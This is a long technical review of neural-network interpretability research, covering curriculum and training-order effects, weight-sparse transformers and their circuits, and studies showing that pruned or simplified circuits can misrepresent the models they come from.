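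The two results are less closely connected than they may seem. The sharing was between unrelated families, and the researchers did not compare these networks with ones that had learned the same skills in another way, so it is not evidence that learning simple tasks first causes sharing. They also call the task "fairly contrived". But they found something similar in the language model Llama-3.2-1B. When they pruned it for Python code and retrained it, removing random components worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python.

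### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same picture but work very differently inside. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. A neuron's activation across all pixels is also a picture, so a person can look at everything the network computes.

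Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, without having to aim for a particular picture. The site then made mutated versions of the networks that generated the chosen pictures, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Kumar and colleagues took a skull, a butterfly and an apple from the site and trained new networks by gradient descent to reproduce them. The new networks' pictures look practically identical to the originals.

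In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the 12 layers before the output contain irregular patches with no symmetry.

The best evidence comes from weight sweeps, in which the researchers gradually changed one weight and redrew the picture at each value. One weight in the evolved skull network opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem. In the trained skull network, every weight distorts the picture in ways with no obvious meaning. The researchers call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles the picture's two similar halves separately, and entangled, because features that should be independent change together.

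As with modular multiplication, a network can look disorderly only because the researcher is using the wrong coordinates. Kumar and colleagues therefore also examined combinations of neurons and changed all the weights together in random directions. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the copy did not.

They attribute the difference partly to the order of discovery. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, well before any picture looked like a skull, and later networks inherited it. However, this is the order in which a search found features. The training data had no order to vary, because gradient descent used every pixel at every step. Picbreeder also had human judges, random mutations, growing networks and no fixed target, and any of these could explain the result. A closer test of order would be to train a network by gradient descent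 on the skull's ancestors, one after another.

The comparison covers only three small networks, each drawing one picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem, because these models learn arithmetic and calculus at the same time, but the evidence they give is mostly that the models answer similar questions inconsistently. They also doubt that a hand-made curriculum would be enough, because nobody could work out the best order for everything a language model learns.

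### Regular internals without breeding

Later work suggests that breeding isn't necessary. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the activations of the first. They penalized the first network when its activations were hard to compress, which favours regular patterns. With this penalty, ordinary gradient descent produced a butterfly network whose neurons followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely, though the evidence for this is a visual comparison. The method also sped up grokking on division modulo 97, where it reduced the median number of steps a transformer needed to generalize by a factor of about 12 compared with weight decay alone. That figure excludes the work of training the second network.

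Architecture matters too. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that features with a single meaning and circuits that combine them appear only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity.

Order may be more important for preserving a readable structure than for creating one. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built a network by hand that computes the absolute value of x as

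|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

They then trained it on positive inputs only, changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times. When they changed the slope in a single jump, the network partly lost its symmetry. With five or more gradual steps, it stayed accurate on both positive and negative inputs. Networks that had learned the function by gradient descent forgot the negative side even with gradual steps.

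Picbreeder networks also forgot less than trained copies when the new pictures were natural variations, such as a skull with its mouth opening. When the target was a skull with an X painted on one side, all the networks forgot badly. Adding spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks made forgetting worse, perhaps because gradient descent used the new neurons to build features that did not draw on the existing structure. So a gradual curriculum seems to help only if the network already has a suitable structure and the new examples fit it.

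### Starting with six colours

A curriculum can also make a network less readable. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes a tiny network that compresses a colour's red, green and blue values into four numbers and then reconstructs the colour. The aim was for these four-number codes to form a colour wheel.

The team used penalties to push vivid colours towards a flat plane, give their codes a length of 1, keep different colours apart and pull red to a fixed point. Each penalty applied only to examples with the relevant label, and the labels were unreliable. Pure red had the label "red" only about half the time. When the network trained on all colours from the start, the vivid ones formed a colour wheel with red in the planned place. The penalties produced the circle, because points of length 1 on a plane lie on a circle. But they fixed only red's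 position, and the network arranged the other hues around it in the right order.

The team had first tried a curriculum that began with the six primary and secondary colours, then added all the other hues, and finally varied brightness and saturation. In about a quarter of runs the wheel crumpled, leaving colours out of order. The crumpling happened while the network was training on only six colours, which allowed many different arrangements. Colours added later had to fit into whatever arrangement had formed. Sparse strings in the parity task, by contrast, direct the network to the few bits it will need for the full task.

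The team changed how it applied the penalties when it dropped the curriculum, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training order. Colours also have a natural geometry that most concepts lack. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a simple first stage will give a network a simple structure to build on.

### The same examples in a different order

Very few experiments change only the order of the training examples and then look inside the network. There is much more evidence on learning speed, though not all of it favours curricula. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) cites a 2021 study with thousands of runs in which curricula had only marginal benefits on clean data.

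LeDoux's own experiment is the clearest test of the effect of order alone. LeDoux trained a small transformer on addition modulo 9,973, using the same 300,000 sums (0.3% of the total) in four different orders.

| Order of the sums a + b | Accuracy on new sums | Strongest frequencies in the number codes |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the remainder of a after division by 99, then by a | 99.5% after 487 epochs | 101, then 202, 404, 808 and so on |
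| One random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% after 659 epochs | 2,205 at first, later 3,234 |
| A new random order every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs | No clear pattern |
| Sorted by answer | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs | No clear pattern |

LeDoux attributes the difference to how each update changes the weights from which the next one starts. These effects add up across epochs when the order repeats, but largely cancel out when the data is reshuffled. Sorting by answer also repeats the order, but it keeps pulling the network towards a different small group of answers, and the network trained this way never learned even its training sums.

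The first order also determined the main frequency. Successive values of a in that order are usually 99 apart. At frequency 101, a step of 99 is almost exactly one full turn, since 99 × 101 is 9,999, so neighbouring examples look nearly the same. Frequency 101 became the strongest on all six random starts, even though each start used a different sample of sums. In Nanda and colleagues' networks, by contrast, the frequencies varied with the random start.

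Choosing the frequency did not make the network especially simple. By the end, 40 frequencies stood out, although McCracken and colleagues' formula suggests that nine random ones would usually be enough. One of the six runs with this order stalled at 20% to 25% accuracy. LeDoux tested the two failing orders on only one random start each. The effect may be largest when data are scarce. A network trained on 26.5% of the sums modulo 97 also generalized when the order changed every epoch, and fixed orders were only about 20% faster.

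Order can affect language models too. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models with 160 million parameters on the same text, selected to teach an operation like that of an induction head, in three different orders. The best order began with examples of the whole operation and then concentrated on the matching step. Models trained in this order predicted text better overall than models trained in a mixed or reversed order. They did better than the mixed-order models on mathematics and code but not on web text.

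In a larger model with about 1.5 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues moved 1.2 billion tokens of chosen text to the start of training. The matching step formed earlier, and after 82 billion tokens the model performed better than one trained in the ordinary way on 100 billion. This shows that order can affect when a known circuit forms, but not that it makes the finished circuit easier to interpret.

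*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that Pythia models went through the same phases in random order and under three linguistic curricula, but spent different amounts of time in each phase. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama3 8B on mathematics and found that reversing the order changed the model's confidence and uncertainty. Neither study examined circuits, and their measurements can't show whether the models learned different algorithms.

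## Language models trained with mostly zero weights

Limiting the number of non-zero weights removes most of a network's connections, which changing the examples or their order does not do. A penalty with a similar aim never led to grokking in modular addition, but Gao and colleagues had more success with language models. They trained small ones with nearly all weights at zero, and some of the resulting circuits are simple enough to draw in full. These models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary model with the same capability.

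Earlier researchers tried gentler constraints. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation, so that fewer neurons were strongly active at once. In blinded ratings, more neurons matched a recognisable concept, with little or no loss in performance. But *Softmax Linear Units* reports signs that the new function made some features readable by hiding others. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, gave each neuron a position in space and penalised every connection in proportion to its length. Small networks trained this way formed modules visible to the naked eye, but Liu and colleagues left large models to future work. Other researchers trained image networks to form separate clusters of neurons. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) reports that these networks had smaller circuits for each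 class of image, but the clusters were no more specialised in particular classes.

Making most weights zero gives a stronger guarantee. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post by a member of Gao's team, explains that this sparsity ensures few connections between features and no interference weights, which are connections that exist only because features share neurons.

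### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues trained transformers much like GPT-2 on Python code written by two of OpenAI's GPT-4 models. About 10 billion tokens were deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion were closer to ordinary code. The team hoped the simple code would make circuits easier to find in small models, but did not test this.

Each training step has two parts:

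1. The optimizer updates all the weights, including those currently at zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same share.

Suppose a matrix has the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0, and training keeps only the two largest in magnitude after each update. If an update changes them to 0.8, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, then 0.8 and 0.4 are kept and the other two are set to zero. A zero weight can become nonzero again, but only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than one of the previously kept weights.

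All weights can be nonzero at the start of training, and the number allowed usually falls over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. The team also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network. They left one component dense, a table that predicts the next token from the current one alone. The table is easy to understand, and it means the few nonzero weights elsewhere don't have to store common token pairs.

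To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means it gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. A circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Its edges are the non-zero weights between nodes. Circuit size is the number of edges, averaged over the 20 tasks. Pruning is laborious, because the team ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task to find good settings.

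### A circuit for closing a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The model solves this task with 12 nodes and 9 edges.

To follow the circuit, it helps to know how an attention head chooses where to look. The head calculates a query for the current token and a key for each earlier one. The larger the product of query and key, the more weight the earlier token gets. The head then averages a third quantity, the value, using these weights. In most models, queries, keys and values are lists of numbers, but this circuit uses a single number for each:

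1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is always about the same positive number, so the head attends mainly to the opening mark and copies its type.
3. A positive result raises the score of the double mark, and a negative result raises that of the single mark.

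As an example with invented numbers, suppose the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at each of nine other tokens. The opening mark then gets an attention weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 0.94. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, and the other tokens' values are zero, the head outputs 0.94 for a double mark and −0.94 for a single mark.

The model could still do the task when Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, but its performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuit. They also tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all kinds of code. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing the query. A constant is therefore a good approximation, reproducing about four fifths of the query's overall contribution.

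The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, and this task uses nine of them. The others may serve other behaviours, and some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in the training data.

### Counting brackets by averaging

Another task is to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether it is inside another list. The circuit starts with a channel that detects opening brackets. An attention head with almost equal weights on all tokens averages this channel, which gives

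depth signal ∝ opening brackets so far / tokens so far

A second head turns the signal into a yes-or-no output. It has a fixed alternative to attending to any token, so it outputs almost nothing until the signal is strong enough to outweigh that alternative. Above this threshold, the head makes the model write two closing brackets.

Using an average to count brackets can cause mistakes because the average also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.04. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, so the model correctly closes both. In 100 tokens, the same two brackets give only 0.02, so we would expect the model to wrongly close just one. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment should cause the opposite mistake. In 40 tokens, that bracket and the single opening bracket of a flat list would also give 0.05, so the model would close two brackets when only one needs closing.

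Both failures occurred in the full, unpruned model. On long lists, the errors varied with the strength of the depth signal. These results are strong evidence for the explanation because it predicted mistakes that nobody would look for by studying ordinary code. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. They may use an average too, but other ways of counting could also fail as lists get longer.

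Gao and colleagues simplified the diagram by hand to 7 nodes and 4 edges, removing parts that seemed redundant and strengthening others to compensate. Replacing one removed part with a scaled copy of an earlier signal raised the loss per token by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 for deleting it, so the part was mostly but not wholly redundant. The finished diagram also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 edges between them.

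A third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token that defines its type. When the name appears again, a later head finds that copy and retrieves the type. The two steps resemble those of an induction head. The researchers could only partly interpret this circuit. They spent about a day on each of the three circuits. They had picked tasks that looked simple, so the other 17 circuits may be harder to interpret.

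### Smaller circuits, weaker models

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code equally well. On average across tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, whatever target task loss they set for pruning.

Part of this difference could arise automatically. If two circuits each have 100 nodes, the one from the denser model will have more edges, even though a person has to understand the same number of nodes. The worked examples are better evidence of readability than the ratio, since they show what the nodes represent and how they interact.

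For a model of fixed size, a tighter limit on the number of non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues describe this trade-off as a frontier, meaning the best combinations of capability and readability that their method can reach. Widening the model without adding non-zero weights improves the frontier, giving better predictions and smaller circuits. A wider model has more positions for its non-zero weights, and each neuron has fewer connections. However, the team could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

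More training improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger. In models trained on modular addition, by contrast, longer training removed the remains of memorised answers and left a cleaner algorithm.

Smaller circuits can also have nodes that are harder to describe. The team tested whether they could replace each node in a circuit with an on/off switch, which would make it easier to describe. This worked better in models with more non-zero weights, but those models had larger circuits. A switch may not be enough in the bracket circuit, for example, because its depth signal must distinguish between no list, a flat list and a nested list.

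### Why sparse training is expensive

Training a model with mostly zero weights takes about as much compute and memory as training a dense model of the same total size, because the training procedure has to work out which weights to keep. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, a model with a million non-zero weights has a billion places where a weight could be. The optimizer calculates an update for each place and stores running averages of its past gradients, as it would for a dense model that could use all billion weights.

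Computer hardware makes it hard to skip the zeros. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, up to 128 by 256 at a time. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Because the non-zero weights are scattered irregularly, a program that handles only those weights must use the slower units. Gao and colleagues found that this is faster only when fewer than about 1% of the weights are non-zero. Even then, calculating the weight updates involves multiplying two dense matrices. A chip designed for sparse models would help, but it would need extra wiring to bring any weight to any arithmetic unit, so Gao and colleagues expect dense models to remain more efficient.

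Even with better hardware, a sparse model would need many more neurons than a dense model to represent as much, if the superposition hypothesis is right, because it has too few connections to spread its features over shared neurons. The sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained still had a little superposition, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that some sharing may be useful to a network, in which case removing all of it would always make the network less capable.

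Some of this computation is avoidable. Many neurons in the sparse models never became active, and Gao and colleagues did not use the fastest possible programs. Even so, they do not expect to train the most capable models this way. They aim to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Such a model could reveal circuits to look for in larger models.

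### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

Training rewards accurate translation between the two models. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalises any difference between their predictions and the dense model's. With four layers, each made up of an attention part and an MLP part, there are 256 ways to choose which model supplies each part. Training covers only the hybrids that switch models once, which takes much less compute but doesn't directly ensure that the other hybrids match the dense model's predictions.

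The team tested the bridges by editing a single channel in the sparse model and translating the edit into the dense one. In the quotation task, they gave the model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and edited the channel that encodes the type of mark as if the mark were single. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In another task, they edited a channel that distinguishes `while True`, which needs a colon, from `return True`, which does not. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

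These edits show that the dense model responds to the translated features, but it may not calculate or use them through the same circuit, because the bridge could produce a direction that changes the answer in some other way. The researchers also chose the channels by hand and report only two examples, so the bridges are a promising tool for testing hypotheses about dense models rather than a general way to interpret them.

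### Describing single weights

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things in other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters across all the text a model handles.

They set one weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a small Python program that returns true or false for every token. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the best description was that the token is `import` or `from`.

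To score a description, let L₀ be the normal loss and D the rise in loss when the weight is zero everywhere. The researchers restored the weight only where the description is true, which gives a loss L₁, and then only where it is false, which gives L₂:

recovery = 1 − (L₁ − L₀)/D

inverse = 1 − (L₂ − L₀)/D

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only on tokens where the description is true leaves 0.0001 of the rise, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only on the other tokens leaves 0.0008, so the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens. The limit on tokens rules out descriptions like "any token", which would otherwise get a perfect score.

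Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested the chosen descriptions on new text. For the strictest measure, they used ten separate samples and required a high average score that was unlikely to be due to chance variation between samples.

| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on new text | Pass robustly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
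| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, varied text (Pythia, 70 million parameters) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights. The model in the top row is from Gao and colleagues. The two story models have the same architecture and training text, so they give the fairest comparison. They come from *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), which reproduces Gao and colleagues' main results but argues that pruned circuits can misrepresent what the model does.

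Most weights still fail, even in the sparse models, partly because many have so little effect that measurement noise hides any pattern. About a quarter of the large-effect weights in the sparse models pass. Dense models have hardly any large-effect weights, presumably because they spread the computation over more connections. But even among weights with similar effects, a larger share pass in the sparse models.

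Most of the descriptions also only check whether the current token is on a list, and few use more than two or three neighbouring tokens. A weight that matters "inside an open string" or "when the text is about a person" could have a clear role and still fail. The pass rate varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The difference between sparse and dense models is therefore more trustworthy than the 15% figure.

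Although a description that passes the test does not cover what the weight then does, it can correct a vaguer account of a neuron. For example, one neuron in the Python model seemed to detect numbers, but its nine input weights responded to different kinds of numbers, such as those with one, two or three digits.

### Removing weights after training

If sparsity alone made networks readable, one could get a readable model with much less compute by training a dense model and then deleting most of its weights. Zhang tested this on vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images. The main model, DeiT-III, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights and retrained it to recover accuracy. After retraining, accuracy was within a few points of the original at 70% but about 20 points lower at 90%.

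For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the model's own decisions about that class. These circuits contained about 3 times fewer weights than the dense model's at 70% sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90%, but only because the whole model had fewer weights. The average circuit included 15.0% of the dense model's nodes and between 15.6% and 15.9% of the pruned models' nodes. That is more than 11,000 nodes for a single class, too many for anyone to read as Gao and colleagues read their circuits.

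The circuits contained what the classes depended on, so missing parts are unlikely to explain the lack of improvement. In a model pruned to 70% without retraining, restoring the deleted weights inside each class's original circuit undid 93% of the damage to the classes. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

Single neurons did not become consistently more readable either. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the neurons most important to a class distinguished it from other classes with a score of 0.853 in the original model and 0.791 after pruning to 70% and retraining. However, retraining without pruning lowered the score further, to 0.773. In a second model, pruning made neurons less selective than retraining alone did. Zhang also used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features.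 Pruning made these features less selective in both models.

Zhang's explanation is that training under a sparsity limit can organise a computation around few connections, whereas later pruning removes connections from a computation that has already formed. This fits Gao and colleagues' results, but the two studies also differ in their data, their architecture and how sparse their models were. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this explanation more directly.

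### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Since these models need so much compute largely because their weights are sparse, one alternative is to limit activations instead. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on short children's stories. In their main model, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can affect the output for a given token.

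A language model described 100 of these neurons and used the descriptions to predict whether the neurons would activate on new examples. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For neurons in a dense model with equally many neurons, the predictions were right 66.7% of the time, so extra width explains only a small part of the gain.

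The cost in width was modest. Over 35 models, the loss roughly followed

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP layers relative to the residual stream and K is the number of neurons that can be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 therefore requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. Compared with a fully dense model of equal loss, the main model had eight times as many neurons per layer. This is much less than the cost of sparse weights, but it comes from very small models and a single random start.

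The resulting circuits are also less complete. For the story opening "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons reproduced 95% of the model's probability for "eat". With those neurons removed, the model still gave "eat" a fifth of its original probability. Of 15 further prompts, 14 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that met the same 95% standard. But each circuit explains only one prediction, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits cover a whole task. The connections between neurons remain dense, and the circuits leave out the attention heads, so they show which neurons matter but not how information moves between tokens.

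OpenAI suggests reducing the compute needed by either training more efficiently or extracting sparse circuits from existing models. Recent work has mostly taken the second approach. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports circuits with up to 100 times fewer edges after further training that makes attention sparse. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the weight matrices of GPT-2 Small as products of sparse matrices. They used 20.6 million tokens to match the loss of a weight-sparse model that used 2.9 billion, but the smaller figure excludes the text originally used to train GPT-2.

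Neither approach shows that a large model can learn readable circuits from the start. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues write that keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is still a challenge, and that weight-sparse training takes much more compute than ordinary training.

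## Do the small circuits describe the model?

Gao and colleagues judged circuits mainly by their size and by how well they did a task with the rest of the model pruned away. A circuit can be small and do the task well but still work differently from the model it came from. In a February 2026 replication of their work, Drori found several such cases.

Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and pruned them on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and choosing a question mark or a full stop. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked readable. In the two-name task, for example, one node was positive when the first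 name was female and negative when it was male, and it lowered the score of "him". The main result mostly held up, but four further tests cast doubt on what the circuits mean.

### Four tests of the pruned circuits

Drori changed the right answers in the he-or-she task to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect a model trained on ordinary stories to contain a circuit for this. Pruning still produced one with about 30 nodes, which gave the right answer a probability of about 95%. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit for something that the model presumably never does.

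In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last word to the name. A pruned circuit for choosing "he" or "she" keeps this head but none of the nodes that calculate its queries and keys, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes are active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. Someone reading the circuit would conclude that the model averages over the sentence, when it actually looks up the name.

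Some nodes changed meaning after pruning. One node had negative activations on female names in the pruned model but positive activations on male names in the original. Another separated questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the original its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

**Failure on new prompts.** Drori pruned only on prompts with one male and one female name, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him", meaning Leo. A circuit can solve these prompts by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules give different answers when both names are male. After "when Leo was at the store, Samuel urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

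The full model was right 81% of the time on same-gender prompts and 89% on the others, so it must have mostly used the first name. Drori ran pruning 100 times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. Of the 77 runs that reached the target loss, many produced circuits that gave the right answer almost no probability on same-gender prompts. Pruning is a kind of training with its own training distribution, and here that distribution allowed a shortcut. Adding same-gender prompts would presumably remove this shortcut, but researchers would have to know about the shortcut to know which prompts to add.

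### How pruning can find the wrong circuit

Pruning searches a huge number of subsets of the model for a small one with a low loss, and nothing in this search favors subsets that resemble the full model. Drori notes that earlier researchers got good results on vision tasks just by masking parts of networks whose weights were random.

The search can go wrong when the effects of removed components cancel. Suppose one component outside the circuit adds 5 to the score of "he" and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the answer unchanged, so pruning discards both as irrelevant, although removing either one alone would change the answer a lot. With thousands of components to choose from, the search can find sets whose effects cancel in a way that preserves the answer.

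Layer normalization is another. Before a transformer calculates its output, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the full stream has 10 units in the direction that favours the right answer and 40 units at right angles to it. Rescaled to length 1, the useful part is

10 / √(10² + 40²) = 0.24

If pruning leaves 1 useful unit and 0.5 of everything else, the useful part becomes

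1 / √(1² + 0.5²) = 0.89

The pruned model has a tenth of the signal but gives a more confident answer. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits also handled same-gender prompts better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, which surprised Drori. Fixing the scaling is therefore not a complete remedy.

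Researchers who split a network's weights into simple components have run into similar problems when pruning. They propose removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the parts outside the circuit, instead of all of them at once. If the outside parts don't matter, removing any subset of them should do no harm. In the cancellation example, removing only one of the two components would expose the problem. An adversary needs limits, because it could also break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on particular inputs. One limit is to make it choose a single set of removals for a whole batch of examples.

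Gao and colleagues acknowledged that replacing the activations of removed nodes with their averages is an imperfect test. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, replaces them with values they take on other text and also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. Gao and colleagues' circuits do not fully pass it. They argued that unusual activations should hurt a circuit much more often than they help it. That is probably true when nodes are removed at random, but a search for the smallest circuit favors the removals that help.

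Drori's circuits differ from theirs because Drori replaced removed nodes with zero instead of their average. Zeros usually gave smaller circuits, which seemed like an improvement at the time. Drori now thinks averages may have given more faithful circuits, even if that meant using about 100 nodes for a task as simple as he-or-she. Optimizing circuit size can reward a misleading explanation in this way. The circuit with equal attention is another example, since it is small partly because it leaves out the lookup.

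Drori also measured faithfulness directly, as the share of the model's 20 most important nodes that appear in the circuit. All the circuits scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes seemed only to keep activations in their usual range, so Drori doubts that this is the right measure either.

Drori treats these results as evidence of a flaw in the pruning method, and as little evidence about sparse training. A sparse model could have simple internals even if pruning describes them wrongly. Gao and colleagues also used their bracket circuit to correctly predict mistakes in the unpruned model, so at least some pruned circuits capture something real about the model. It is not yet known whether sparse models would keep their advantage under a pruning method that required faithfulness.

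### Many explanations for one network

Even with a better pruning method, more than one explanation might remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and calculates XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler steps produce XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

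The researchers found 85 circuits in this network that calculate XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, which makes 45,543 explanations in total. The researchers also started from two candidate formulas and looked for neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps, even under interventions. Both formulas fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

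As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, which is weak evidence that richer training tasks can narrow the choice.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is little evidence to distinguish the explanations. But a much larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different, but think someone would have to show why.

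They also consider the view that multiple explanations are harmless if each one predicts and helps control the network. This is reasonable as long as the explanations agree on the inputs that matter. Drori's two pronoun rules agreed on every prompt used for pruning but disagreed on another kind of prompt.

### Explanations that fit only familiar inputs

Simplifying a model's activations can cause the same problem without removing any components. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. It then reduced the queries and keys of an attention head to four dimensions, a common way to make them easier to plot and read.

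On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed. The reduced queries and keys seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that the original needed for harder strings.

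Another simplification, in which Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token, erred in the opposite direction. The simplified model matched the original well except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better. A simplified model can therefore make a network seem to generalize worse or better than it does.

A similar gap appeared in models trained to predict Java code one character at a time. Simplified heads matched the original less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that seems to be an induction head. When the next character belonged to a name that had appeared earlier, simplifying this head cut agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on another language. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code offers other clues about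 which bracket comes next.

### Deep circuits that look shallow

Researchers also study large models by training a sparse imitation. A transcoder is a separate network that imitates an MLP layer with only a few features active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature detected in one layer can contribute directly to the imitated outputs of all later layers. This avoids listing the same feature again in every layer, but it also means the transcoder can skip steps that the original model takes.

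*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a network with hand-set weights. The network calculates

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

The network's first layer computes two XORs, and its second layer combines them. The transcoder reproduced every output perfectly but used no second-layer features, so its circuit shows one step instead of two. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that make the expression true and others for the false cases.

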